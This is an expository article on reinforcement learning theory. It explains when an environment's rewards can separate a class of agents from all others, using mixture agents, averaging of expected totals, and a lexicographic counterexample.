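# Which Sets of Agents a Reinforcement Learning Environment Can Reward, and Which It Cannot

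## Agents, environments and expected total reward

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numbers that score the results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. The system is called the agent, the numbers are called rewards, and the environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions, including the scoring. The designer of an environment can influence behaviour by rewarding certain conduct, so that agents that show it receive more reward than agents that don't.

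Given a class of agents, such as all those that never press a certain button, can a designer choose an environment whose rewards favour these agents and no others? *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Quarel and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact answer to one version of this question.

A minimal example is an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is *a*, and no other reward. Saying that it favours agents that open with *a* leaves several questions unanswered. An agent that chooses between *a* and *b* by a fair coin toss has an expected total reward of 1/2, and it is unclear whether it counts as favoured. An agent that opens with *a* and then behaves terribly gets the same reward as one that opens with *a* and then behaves well. An agent's first action may also depend on what it observes beforehand, so whether it opens with *a* may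 not be fixed.

### The formal setting

Alexander and colleagues fix finite, non-empty sets of actions, observations and rewards, where the rewards are rational numbers between −1 and 1. A percept is an observation paired with a reward. The environment sends the agent a percept, the agent responds with an action, and this repeats forever. A history is any finite initial segment of the resulting sequence. It can end with a percept or an action, or be empty.

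An agent is a function that takes a history ending in a percept and returns a probability for each action. An environment is a function that takes a history that is empty or ends in an action and returns a probability for each possible next percept. These definitions come almost unchanged from *Universal Intelligence* by Legg and Hutter (2007), who wanted to measure machine intelligence and openly ignored the machine's internal workings. Under these definitions, an efficient algorithm and a huge look-up table that produce the same actions are the same agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) also treats agents and environments as stochastic functions of history.

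The agent's input is the whole history, including past rewards, so a program that changes its behaviour as rewards come in is still a single agent, and its learning is part of the function. By contrast, a policy in the later discussion of finite decision processes chooses actions from the current state alone. The environment moves first, so the first reward arrives before the agent has done anything, and the reward for the first action comes with the second percept.

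Both the agent and the environment may use chance. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen compared the four versions of the framework obtained by allowing or excluding chance in each. With whole-number rewards, they found no two versions that can be converted into each other in both directions while preserving which agents do better than others. They left open whether the same holds for fractional rewards.

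### Computing the expected total

Write $\pi$ for an agent, $\mu$ for an environment and $h$ for a history. Multiply together the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the actions in $h$, each at the point where it occurs, and call the product $P^{\pi}(h)$. Do the same with the environment's probabilities for the percepts and call that $P_{\mu}(h)$. The chance that the pair produces $h$ is then $P^{\pi}(h)\,P_{\mu}(h)$. If $R(h)$ is the sum of the rewards in $h$, the expected reward over the first $t$ rounds is

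$$V^{\pi}_{\mu,t} = \sum_{h} R(h)\,P^{\pi}(h)\,P_{\mu}(h),$$

where the sum runs over all histories of $t$ percepts and $t$ actions. The expected total reward $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$, or $V$ for short, is the limit of this quantity as $t$ grows.

A slightly more complex environment illustrates the sum. It has two actions, *a* and *b*. The first percept is a blank observation with reward 0. After the first action, a lamp turns green or red, each with probability 1/2. The second percept shows the lamp's colour and includes a reward of 1/2 if the first action was *a* and 0 if it was *b*. The second action earns a reward of 1/2 if it matches the lamp (*a* for green, *b* for red) and 0 otherwise. Every later reward is 0.

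Let the first agent play *a* always. Let the second toss a fair coin for its opening move and then follow the lamp. These are the histories that at least one of them can produce:

| First action | Lamp | Second action | Total reward | Probability, always-*a* agent | Probability, lamp-following agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | green | *a* | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| *a* | red | *a* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
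| *a* | red | *b* | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| *b* | green | *a* | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| *b* | red | *b* | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The always-*a* agent has V = 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. The lamp-follower has V = 1/4 · (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 3/4. The two agents have the same expected total reward, even though the always-*a* agent ignores everything it observes and the lamp-follower gets the second move right every time. To favour agents that follow the lamp, a designer would have to change the rewards.

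### When the total does not exist

The limit in the definition of V can fail to exist. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an environment that answers the agent's *t*-th action with reward $(-1)^t$, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 whatever the agent does. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, point out that requiring rewards of zero or more would rule this case out. Such rewards can still add up without bound. In Legg and Hutter's example game, two coins are tossed each round and the player wins a dollar for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the rounds on average, so the agent's expected total is infinite if the game never ends.

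The textbook remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward *t* steps away by $\gamma^t$ for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. Legg and Hutter objected that any such factor fixes a horizon, about 20 steps in this case, and that some task will always need a longer one. They observed that discounting both keeps the sum finite and determines the relative weight of early and late rewards. They left both to the environment, by requiring that its total reward never exceed 1.

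Alexander and colleagues likewise build no discount factor into V. With a finite reward set, positive rewards cannot keep shrinking, but the environment can give them with ever smaller probability. For example, a designer can make the *t*-th good action worth $2^{-t}$ in expectation by having the environment give a reward of 1 for it with probability $2^{-t}$.

For the designer's question, an environment is admissible if and only if V exists for every agent, including agents nobody would build. An environment that gives a reward of 1 every time the agent plays *a* is inadmissible, because the agent that always plays *a* has no finite total, even though the agent that always plays *b* has a total of 0. The environment need not be computable, although the same authors require computability when they use environments to measure intelligence.

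### Histories that never happen

An agent is a function on all histories, so it is defined even on histories that its own choices rule out. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two agents. The first plays *a* after every history. The second does too, except that it plays *b* after a history in which its first action was *b* and both percepts so far carried the same observation and reward 0. The two functions differ, but the second agent never starts with *b*, so that history never occurs and both agents always play *a*.

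A history is possible for an agent if the agent gives each of its actions in that history a positive probability at the point where the action occurs. Two agents are equivalent if the same histories are possible for both and they give the same action probabilities after every possible history that ends in a percept. The two agents above are equivalent by this definition.

No environment gives equivalent agents different totals. If two agents act alike after every history that the first can reach in an environment, they produce every history there with the same probability. The proof is by induction on the length of the history. The empty history has probability 1 for both agents. Adding a percept multiplies both probabilities by the same number, which the environment determines. Adding an action multiplies each probability by that agent's own probability of taking the action. These action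 probabilities are equal if the first agent can reach the history so far, and otherwise both products are zero. The agents' expected rewards are therefore equal at every *t*, and so are the limits.

Conversely, if the reward set contains 0 and at least one other value, any two agents that are not equivalent have different values of V in some environment. For two such agents, there is a shortest history that is possible for both and after which they differ, and an action *a* to which they then give different probabilities. The environment sends exactly the percepts of that history as long as the agent takes the history's actions. It then gives a non-zero reward if the agent takes *a*, and gives 0 in every other case. The agents behave identically until the end of that history, so they have the same expected reward up to then. They differ in how likely they are to take *a* next, so their expected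 totals differ.

This means that no pattern of rewards can favour exactly the members of some classes. One such class is "agents that play *a* after every history, possible or not", which contains the first agent of the pair but not the second. The designer has to use "agents that play *a* after every history possible for them" instead. For the same reason, an agent counts as deterministic here if it puts probability 1 on a single action in every history it can reach. It may act randomly after impossible histories, and Alexander and colleagues note that it is then equivalent to some agent that never acts randomly.

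The argument proves more than the statement about equivalent agents, because a history can also go unreached when the environment never sends the percepts in it. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a history "realizable" if a given agent and environment produce it together with non-zero probability. Only the agent's behaviour on realizable histories can affect its expected total reward. In the environment that gives a reward of 1 for opening with *a*, the agent's response to any first percept other than the one the environment sends therefore makes no difference. A designer who wants agents to open with *a* whatever they observe first can have the environment draw the first percept at random, with a non-zero probability for each of the finitely many percepts, and then give a reward of 1 for *a*. V is then the agent's overall probability of opening with *a*, plus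 a constant (the average first reward, which is the same for every agent). Only an agent certain to open with *a* after every first percept gets the highest possible V.

### Four meanings of "favour exactly these agents"

The weakest requirement is that, in some single environment, no member of the class has the same V as any agent outside it. Alexander and colleagues call such a class "discernable" (their spelling). Members may score above, below and between non-members, since V only has to determine whether an agent belongs to the class.

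A designer will usually want more, namely that every member score above every non-member. The same paper's term "separable" covers this case and also the case where every member scores below every non-member. Reversing the sign of every reward does not generally turn the second case into the first, because agents observe their rewards and may react to the change. Alexander and Hutter proved that an agent in the reversed environment earns the negative of what its "dual" would earn in the original. The dual acts as the agent would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign.

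Another demand is that members end with a positive total and non-members with a negative one, as the everyday words reward and punishment suggest. This demand depends on the position of zero, which often matters very little to behaviour. Alexander and Hutter remark that an agent that knows the environment's rewards perfectly would not act differently if every reward dropped by 1. The exception is an agent that can quit. It would do best to play a slot machine forever if the machine pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but to leave at once if it pays between −1 and 0.

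The designer may instead want the members to be exactly the optimal agents, those whose V no other agent exceeds. This is the natural requirement if the designer expects the agent to end up doing the best its environment allows. It does not restrict how the non-members compare with one another.

The first small environment shows that these demands are not equivalent. Let *a* and *b* be the only actions, and let *p* be the probability that an agent opens with *a* after the fixed first percept, so that V = *p*. If the target set is the agents with *p* = 1, its members score above all other agents and are exactly the optimal ones. But an agent that chooses by a fair coin toss is outside the set and still has a positive expected total of 1/2, and changing the reward for *b* to −1 only lowers that total to 0. Now let the target set be the agents whose first action is deterministic, so that *p*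 is 0 or 1. All other agents score strictly between 0 and 1, so no member ties with a non-member, but some members score below every non-member and the rest score above. The agents with *p* > 1/2 do score above all others, but most of them are not optimal.

Whether an environment can reward a given class of agents therefore depends on what is required of the environment. The theorem of Alexander and colleagues is about separable classes, and it relates them to discernable ones using agents that choose another agent at random and act as that agent throughout.

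## Mixing agents by lot

A program can mix several agents by drawing one of them by lot, with fixed probabilities, at the start of an interaction and acting as that agent until the end. Alexander and colleagues took the idea from sortition, the practice of choosing officials by lottery, which goes back to ancient Athens.

An agent here is a function from histories to action probabilities. A program could pick one of several agents at random when it starts and store the choice in memory, but a function has no start-up step and no memory. Each action is drawn at random from the probabilities the function gives, and the only record of the draw is the action itself.

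Some programs do not correspond to any such function. Alexander and colleagues describe a program that reads the computer's clock at the start and acts as one agent if the clock shows "AM" and as another if it shows "PM". The clock reading is not part of the history, so no function of the history can depend on it. The result of a lottery is not part of the history either, but unlike the time of day, it has known probabilities, and the history contains the agent's past actions, which are evidence about which agent was drawn.

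### The formula

Let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ be the agents and $w_1,\dots,w_n$ their chances in the draw, all positive and adding up to 1. As before, $P^{\pi}(h)$ is the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the actions in $h$. If the environment supplies the percepts in $h$, the lottery program takes the actions in $h$ with probability $\sum_i w_i P^{\pi_i}(h)$. Write $hy$ for the history $h$ followed by the action $y$. The chance that the program takes $y$ next, given what it has done so far, is a ratio of two such sums. Alexander and colleagues use this ratio to define the mixture agent, written $\sigma$ here:

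$$\sigma(y\mid h)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P^{\pi_i}(hy)}{\sum_i w_i\,P^{\pi_i}(h)}.$$

If the denominator is zero, none of the agents could have taken the actions in $h$, and the definition gives every action the same probability. This choice is arbitrary but harmless, because behaviour after impossible histories never affects V.

Since $P^{\pi_i}(hy)=P^{\pi_i}(h)\,\pi_i(y\mid h)$, the formula can also take this form:

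$$\sigma(y\mid h)=\sum_i w_i(h)\,\pi_i(y\mid h),\qquad w_i(h)=\frac{w_i\,P^{\pi_i}(h)}{\sum_j w_j\,P^{\pi_j}(h)}.$$

The mixture $\sigma$ averages the action probabilities of its parts, using weights that depend on the history and follow Bayes' rule. Alexander and colleagues suggest picturing somebody who believes that one of the agents is choosing the actions but doesn't know which. This person starts with the weights $w_i$ and, after each action, raises the weights of the agents that were more likely to take it. The weights always add up to 1, as do each agent's action probabilities, so the mixture's action probabilities do too, and $\sigma$ is an agent in the required sense.

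The weights don't depend on the environment's probabilities. Given the same history, the environment sends each percept with the same probability whichever agent is acting, so the percept itself is no evidence about which agent was drawn. A high reward therefore doesn't raise the weight of an agent that tends to earn high rewards, and a mixture of a good agent and a bad one doesn't learn to act like the good one. An agent that tries both and keeps the one that earns more is also a valid agent, but it isn't this mixture.

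### An example, and a different kind of randomness

Suppose *a* and *b* are the only actions. One agent plays *a* with probability 0.9 at every step and another plays it with probability 0.2, whatever they observe. An equal mixture of the two plays *a* at the first step with probability 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.55.

Suppose the mixture plays *a* first. The weight of the 0.9 agent rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the other agent's weight falls to about 0.18. The chance of a second *a* is then 0.425/0.55, or about 0.77. After two *a*'s, the chance of a third is about 0.87. If the mixture plays *b* first, the chance that *a* comes next is only about 0.28. The mixture's probabilities change even though neither agent's do, because each action is evidence about which agent is acting.

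It is easy to confuse the mixture with an agent that tosses a fair coin before every action to decide which of the two to imitate for that one step. That agent plays *a* with probability 0.55 every time, regardless of what it did before. The difference is already visible in the first two actions:

| First two actions | 0.9 agent | 0.2 agent | Equal mixture | Fresh coin at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
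| *a*, *a* | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.425 | 0.3025 |
| *a*, *b* | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 | 0.2475 |
| *b*, *a* | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 | 0.2475 |
| *b*, *b* | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.325 | 0.2025 |

In every row the mixture's probability is the average of the two agents' probabilities. The fresh-coin agent's is not.

Mixing agents by lot differs most clearly from randomizing at each step when one agent always plays *a* and the other always plays *b*. Their equal mixture plays *a* first with probability 1/2. If it does, the weight of "always *b*" drops to zero and the mixture plays *a* forever. It therefore produces *aa* with probability 1/2 and never produces *ab*. An agent that flips a fair coin at each step produces each of these sequences with probability 1/4.

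In an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the first two actions match and no other reward, "always *a*", "always *b*" and their mixture all have V = 1, but the fresh-coin agent has only 1/2. If the environment instead rewards the first two actions for differing, both agents and their mixture have V = 0, and the fresh-coin agent again has 1/2. So an agent that re-draws at every step can do worse or better than every agent it imitates. Alexander and colleagues wanted a way of combining agents that rules this out, so that two agents' weaknesses can't compound each other, though their strengths can't either.

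### The same distinction in game theory

Game theorists call a lottery over complete plans a mixed strategy, and a separate random choice at each decision point a behaviour strategy. Harold Kuhn proved a theorem connecting the two in 1953. As stated in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025), every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability if and only if the game has perfect recall. Perfect recall means that players remember everything they knew and did at earlier moves. Agents in this framework have it by definition, since their input is the whole history. The mixture agent is the behaviour strategy that corresponds to the lottery.

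The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) converts a lottery over plans into a behaviour strategy, using the same division as the formula above. The lottery gives probability 2/12 to the plan "*b*, then *e*", 5/12 to "*b*, then *f*", and the rest to plans that open with *a*. The player therefore opens with *b* with probability 2/12 + 5/12 = 7/12, and the matching behaviour strategy chooses *e* after *b* with probability (2/12) ÷ (7/12) = 2/7.

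The same textbook has an example of what goes wrong without memory. A player moves twice and forgets the first move before making the second. The first choice is between *a* and *b*, the second between *c* and *d*, and the player wants *ac* half the time and *bd* the other half. Let *p* be the probability of *a* and *q* the probability of *c*. To avoid *ad*, the player needs *p*(1 − *q*) = 0, which means *p* = 0 or *q* = 1. But *p* = 0 rules out *ac*, and *q* = 1 rules out *bd*. For the same reason, an agent that couldn't see its own past actions couldn't produce the mixture of "always *a*" with "always *b*".

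*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) considers the probability distributions over histories that randomised decision rules can produce. If each decision can depend on all earlier observations and actions, any weighted average of two such distributions can also be produced by some decision rule. With limited memory, choosing a strategy by lot at the start is not always equivalent to randomising each action. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) therefore distinguishes a lottery over bounded-memory strategies from a single strategy that averages their action probabilities in each state.

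Conversely, replacing step-by-step randomness with a lottery over deterministic strategies can require infinitely many strategies. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) gives the example of a strategy that flips a coin every round. It generates infinitely many action sequences, so no lottery over finitely many deterministic strategies can reproduce it. Alexander and colleagues mix only finitely many agents, so an agent that flips a coin every round is not a mixture of deterministic agents.

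### Why the totals average

The central result about mixtures is that in any environment $\mu$ where every part has an expected total reward,

$$V^{\sigma}_{\mu}=w_1V^{\pi_1}_{\mu}+\dots+w_nV^{\pi_n}_{\mu}.$$

The claim is obvious for the lottery program, but it needs a proof for the mixture agent, which is a formula that involves no lottery. Alexander and colleagues' proof starts with the probabilities of histories and derives the totals from them.

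The first step is to show that for every history $h$

$$P^{\sigma}(h)=\sum_i w_i\,P^{\pi_i}(h).$$

The argument is by induction on the length of the history. For the empty history, both sides are 1, because the weights add up to 1. Adding a percept changes neither side, because $P^{\pi}$ counts only the agent's own choices. That leaves the case where an action $y$ follows a history $g$, so that

$$P^{\sigma}(gy)=P^{\sigma}(g)\,\sigma(y\mid g).$$

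By the induction hypothesis, $P^{\sigma}(g)$ equals $\sum_i w_i P^{\pi_i}(g)$, which is the denominator in the formula for $\sigma(y\mid g)$. If $P^{\sigma}(g)$ is not zero, multiplying it by $\sigma(y\mid g)$ cancels the denominator and leaves the numerator, $\sum_i w_i P^{\pi_i}(gy)$, as required. If $P^{\sigma}(g)$ is zero, then every $P^{\pi_i}(g)$ is zero too, because the weights are positive and the terms can't be negative. Both sides are then zero for $gy$ as well.

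Next, we multiply both sides by $P_{\mu}(h)$, the product of the environment's probabilities for the percepts in $h$. The left side becomes the probability that the mixture and the environment produce $h$ together, and the right side becomes the weighted average of the same probability for the parts. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) starts from this property, calling a policy a mixture if its distribution over whole histories is the weighted average of the distributions of its parts.

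Now multiply by $R(h)$, the sum of the rewards in $h$, and add up over all histories of $t$ rounds. There are only finitely many, so the order of summation doesn't matter. The result is

$$V^{\sigma}_{\mu,t}=\sum_i w_i\,V^{\pi_i}_{\mu,t}.$$

By assumption, each $V^{\pi_i}_{\mu,t}$ has a limit as $t$ grows, and a weighted sum of finitely many convergent sequences converges to the same weighted sum of their limits. So the mixture's $V$ exists and has the stated value.

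In the environment that gives 1 for two matching actions, the 0.9 agent has V = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the 0.2 agent has V = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. Their average, 0.75, equals the mixture's value calculated from its column in the table, 0.425 + 0.325 = 0.75. The fresh-coin agent has V = 0.505.

Alexander and colleagues extend the result to scores that combine many environments. If a score is a fixed weighted sum of an agent's V in different environments, then a mixture's score is the weighted average of its parts' scores. The same averaging therefore applies whether a designer tests agents in one environment or adds up their results from fifty.

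### No strict reward for members with strict penalty for everyone else

No environment can give every agent in a target class a positive expected total reward and every other agent a negative one, unless the class is empty or contains every agent. This follows from the averaging theorem, but Alexander and colleagues do not state it in their paper.

Suppose an environment did meet the demand. Pick a member $\pi$ with total $x>0$ and a non-member $\rho$ with total $-y<0$. Mix them, giving $\pi$ the weight $y/(x+y)$ and $\rho$ the weight $x/(x+y)$. By the theorem, the mixture has

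$$V=\frac{y}{x+y}\,x-\frac{x}{x+y}\,y=0.$$

Suppose a member of the class earns an expected total of 3/4 and a non-member earns −1/4. An agent that draws lots at the start, acting as the member with probability 1/4 and as the non-member with probability 3/4, has an expected total of 0. The environment therefore fails to give every member a positive total if this agent is in the class, or every non-member a negative total if it isn't.

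The argument makes no assumption about the class, and the environment can be as complicated as the designer likes. The same reasoning also rules out an environment where all members score above *c* and all others score below it, for any number *c*, not just zero.

A mixture whose total is exactly 0 can still be rewarded or punished in every run. Suppose an environment gives 1 if the first action is *a* and −1 if it is *b*, and the mixture is half "always *a*" and half "always *b*". Every run ends with 1 or −1, but V is 0 because it measures only the average.

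A designer can sometimes rule out zero totals on one side, either for the target agents or for all the others. In the environment just described, an agent that opens with *a* with probability *p* has V = 2*p* − 1. Agents with *p* > 1/2 have positive totals, and all others have totals of zero or less, with the coin-tosser (*p* = 1/2) at exactly zero. To target only the agents that are certain to open with *a*, the designer can give 0 for *a* and −1 for *b*. Then V = *p* − 1, which is zero for the target agents and negative for all others.

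### No safety margin

For the same reason, no environment can make every member score at least some fixed amount $\delta$ more than every non-member, even if the dividing score need not be zero.

For any non-member $\rho$ and any member $\pi$, we can choose a whole number $n$ large enough that their totals differ by less than $n\delta$. We then place the mixtures that give $\pi$ the weights $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$ in order between $\rho$ and $\pi$. By the theorem, the totals change along this sequence in equal steps, each smaller than $\delta$. The sequence starts with a non-member and ends with a member, so somewhere a non-member comes directly before a member, and their totals differ by less than $\delta$.

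This holds for every admissible environment and for every class except the two trivial ones. Larger rewards don't help. They increase the distance between $\rho$ and $\pi$, but adding more mixtures between the two brings neighbours as close together as before.

A set can still be separable despite this, because separability requires only that all members' totals lie on one side of all non-members' totals, and the two groups of totals can touch. If all members score above all non-members, the groups meet at a single number, and some agent has exactly that total, because mixing a member with a non-member produces every value in between. That agent is either a member or a non-member, so only one group includes the boundary, while the other comes arbitrarily close to it. For the agents certain to open with *a*, the members are at the boundary. For the agents with *p* > 1/2, the coin-tosser, a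 non-member, is at the boundary.

Mixing a few simple policies can also match the expected total reward of any policy in some decision processes. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau study processes that eventually enter a set of states where no more reward is available, under a condition that limits how slowly any policy can get there. They prove that for *d* reward functions, a lottery over *d* + 1 deterministic policies, each of which looks only at the current state, can match all *d* expected totals of any policy. For a single reward function, the lottery needs only two policies.

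### The premise behind both results

Both impossibility arguments depend on counting every mixture as an agent that the environment has to classify. They fail if only deterministic agents count. In the environment that gives 1 for opening with *a* and −1 for opening with *b*, every deterministic agent has a total of 1 or −1. The environment therefore strictly rewards the agents that open with *a* and strictly penalizes those that open with *b*, with a margin of 2 between the two groups.

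Allowing agents to act randomly isn't enough to restore the arguments. Suppose each agent plays *a* with its own fixed probability *p* after every history, and the target is the agent with *p* = 0, which never plays *a*. The environment gives a reward of 1/2 with the first percept, −1 after the first *a*, and 0 otherwise. The target has V = 1/2. Any agent with *p* > 0, however small, is certain to play *a* eventually in an endless interaction, so it has V = −1/2. Within this family, the environment therefore strictly rewards the target and strictly penalizes every other agent, with a margin of 1.

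The family doesn't include mixtures. An equal mixture of "always *a*" and "always *b*" first plays *a* with probability 1/2, then with probability 1 or 0 depending on its first action. Its V in this environment is 0. A designer who has reason to expect only a restricted class of agents can therefore ask for more than a designer who must allow for all agents.

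## The exact conditions for separating a set of agents

An environment that must classify every agent, including mixtures, can't keep members and non-members of a class a fixed distance apart. For some classes, it can still put all members on one side of a threshold and all other agents on the other. Alexander and colleagues prove exactly which classes these are.

### Three definitions

A set of agents is discernable if, in some admissible environment (one where every agent has a V), no member has the same V as a non-member.

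A set of agents is separable if, in some such environment, the members' totals are all higher than the non-members' totals or all lower. The proof uses an equivalent condition, that the members' totals lie in an interval I, the non-members' totals lie in an interval J, and I and J have no number in common. Intervals here are the convex sets of numbers, which contain every number between any two of their elements, and a single number counts as an interval.

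A set is closed under mixtures if every mixture of its members, with any weights, is also a member. Checking mixtures of two agents is enough, because repeatedly mixing two at a time produces every larger mixture.

### The theorem and its proof

A set of agents is separable if and only if it is discernable and both the set and its complement (all agents outside it) are closed under mixtures. The proof of this theorem uses only one fact about mixtures, which is that a mixture's V is the weighted average of its parts' V.

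Suppose first that some environment separates the set. I and J have no number in common, so no member ties with a non-member there, and the set is discernable. The total of a mixture of members is a weighted average of their totals. Those totals all lie in the interval I, so the mixture's total does too. Every non-member's total lies in J, so the mixture must be a member, and the set is closed under mixtures. The same argument with I and J exchanged shows that the complement is also closed.

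For the other direction, suppose both closures hold, and take an environment in which no member ties with a non-member. Let I be the set of numbers between the totals of any two members, inclusive, and let J be the corresponding set for non-members. Both are intervals, and it remains to show that they don't overlap.

Suppose some number *r* is in both. Then one member has a total of at most *r* and another at least *r*, so some mixture of the two has a total of exactly *r*. For example, if their totals are 0.2 and 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, mixing them with equal weights gives *r*. The mixture is a member because the set is closed under mixtures. In the same way, some mixture of non-members is a non-member with a total of exactly *r*. A member then ties with a non-member, which contradicts the choice of environment.

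If both closures hold, any environment that gives members different scores from non-members already ranks one whole group above the other, so this half of the proof doesn't alter the environment. Closure of the set prevents non-members from scoring between two members, and closure of the complement prevents members from scoring between two non-members.

### Thresholds and half-spaces

If an environment discerns a set, the set's members are exactly the agents whose V in that environment belongs to some collection of numbers. For a discernable set, this collection can take any form. For a separable set, it is all numbers above some threshold *c* or all numbers below it, with *c* itself either included or left out.

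Alexander and colleagues suggest thinking of agents as points in space, with closure under mixtures as the counterpart of convexity. The analogy is exact if an agent's coordinates are the products $P^{\pi}(h)$, one for each history $h$. A mixture's products are the weighted averages of its parts' products, so the mixture lies on the straight line between its parts. Two agents occupy the same point exactly when they are equivalent. If the coordinates are instead the agent's action probabilities after each history, a mixture generally doesn't lie on the line between its parts, because the parts' weights change as actions accumulate.

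In these coordinates the expected reward over $t$ rounds is linear, because it is a sum in which each $P^{\pi}(h)$ is multiplied by a number, $R(h)\,P_{\mu}(h)$, that doesn't depend on the agent. Its limit V is linear too. The agents with V = *c* form a flat slice through the space, and a separable set is a half-space, which consists of all agents on one side of the slice, with or without the slice itself.

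If only the first action counts and the environment always sends the same first percept, each agent can be drawn as a point. With two actions, the point lies on a line segment, at a position given by the agent's probability of taking *a* first, and a threshold cuts the segment once. With three actions, the point lies in a triangle whose corners are the agents certain to take *a*, *b* or *c* first, and a threshold cuts the triangle along a straight line.

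### What each condition contributes

In the sets below, P(*a*) and P(*b*) are an agent's probabilities of opening with *a* or *b* after one particular first percept.

| Set of agents | Discernable | Closed under mixtures | Complement closed under mixtures | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(*a*) above 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P(*a*) from 0.4 to 0.6 | yes | yes | no | no |
| P(*a*) below 0.4 or above 0.6 | yes | no | yes | no |
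| P(*a*) above 1/2, or P(*a*) equal to 1/2 and P(*b*) above 1/4 | no | yes | yes | no |

An environment that sends the relevant percept and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is *a* discerns the first three sets, because V then equals P(*a*) plus a constant.

The set with P(*a*) from 0.4 to 0.6 contains the agents that open with *a* about half the time. Mixing these agents averages their values of P(*a*), so the mixture stays in the set. The complement isn't closed under mixing, because it contains "always *a*" and "always *b*", whose equal mixture has P(*a*) = 1/2. Any environment gives this mixture a total halfway between the totals of its two parts, so no environment, however elaborate, can put the mixture above both or below both, as separating the set from its complement would require. The third set is this complement, so here the two agents are members and their mixture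 is not.

### A tie-break that no reward can express

The last set in the table needs three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. Its definition compares agents by P(*a*), and uses P(*b*) only if P(*a*) is exactly 1/2. Mathematicians call this kind of comparison lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

The set and its complement are both closed under mixing. If at least one member in a mixture has P(*a*) above 1/2, then so does the mixture, because no member has P(*a*) below 1/2. If all the members in the mixture have P(*a*) equal to 1/2, then they all have P(*b*) above 1/4, and so does the mixture. A non-member has P(*a*) below 1/2, or P(*a*) equal to 1/2 and P(*b*) at most 1/4, so the same argument works for the complement with the inequalities reversed.

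Yet no environment separates the set. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for *a* and a small expected bonus for *b*. With a bonus of 0.1, a member that opens with *a* with probability 0.51 and otherwise with *c* has V = 0.51, but a non-member with P(*a*) = 1/2 and P(*b*) = 1/4 has a higher V, 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 puts these two agents in the right order, but a member with P(*a*) = 0.501 and P(*b*) = 0 now has V = 0.501, while the non-member has V = 0.5025. With no bonus, an agent that opens with *a* or *b* with equal probability ties with one that opens with *a* or *c* with equal probability, though only the first is a member.

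Every other environment fails for the same reason. Consider the agents that open with *a*, *b* and *c* with fixed probabilities *p*, *q* and *r*, whatever the first percept, and play *a* ever after. Each is equivalent to a mixture of three deterministic agents, which open with *a*, *b* or *c* for certain and then play *a*. (If a probability is zero, the mixture leaves out that agent.) Let A, B and C be the totals of these three agents in some environment. By the averaging result,

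$$V = Ap + Bq + Cr.$$

Suppose that the environment separates the set with the members on top. The agent with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) is a member and the one with (1/2, 0, 1/2) is not, so B must be greater than C. Now take a small number ε and compare the member (1/2 + ε, 0, 1/2 − ε) with the non-member (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The member's total minus the non-member's is

$$\varepsilon\,(A-C)-\tfrac14\,(B-C).$$

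As ε shrinks, the first term goes to zero and the second stays the same size. For small enough ε, the difference is negative, so the non-member scores higher. If the members are supposed to score lowest, the same argument works with the signs reversed. Therefore no environment separates the set. Since both closures hold, the theorem implies that no environment discerns it either.

In the triangle, the agents with P(*a*) = 1/2 form a line segment, and the set contains half of it. A straight cut along the segment can't separate the two halves, and a cut that separates them by crossing at the midpoint leaves some members of the set that lie just beyond the segment on the wrong side.

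V can't be 1 for every member and 0 for everyone else, because a mixture's V always lies between the totals of its parts. A single number that didn't have to be an average could take those values and so mark the members.

Using two rewards instead of one solves the problem. Suppose that *a* earns a point of the first kind and *b* a point of the second, and that totals of the second kind matter only if totals of the first kind are equal. The members are then exactly the agents whose pair of expected totals ranks above (1/2, 1/4). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies rewards of this kind, starting from a theorem that Hausner published in 1954. Hausner showed that if preferences between lotteries are complete, transitive and unaffected by mixing both options with the same third lottery, then lists of numbers, compared lexicographically, can represent them.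 A single number is enough if the preferences are also continuous, meaning that whenever one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is equally good.

The ranking by P(*a*) and then P(*b*) violates continuity. The agent (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) ranks between (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the agent that always opens with *c*, but no mixture of those two ranks equal to it. Any mixture that gives the *c* agent some weight has P(*a*) below 1/2 and ranks lower, while (1/2, 1/2, 0) itself ranks higher.

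With safety in mind, Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs every difference between safe outcomes. In their example, a planner gives up a high reward to reduce the probability of an unsafe outcome, but takes the higher reward when both routes are equally safe.

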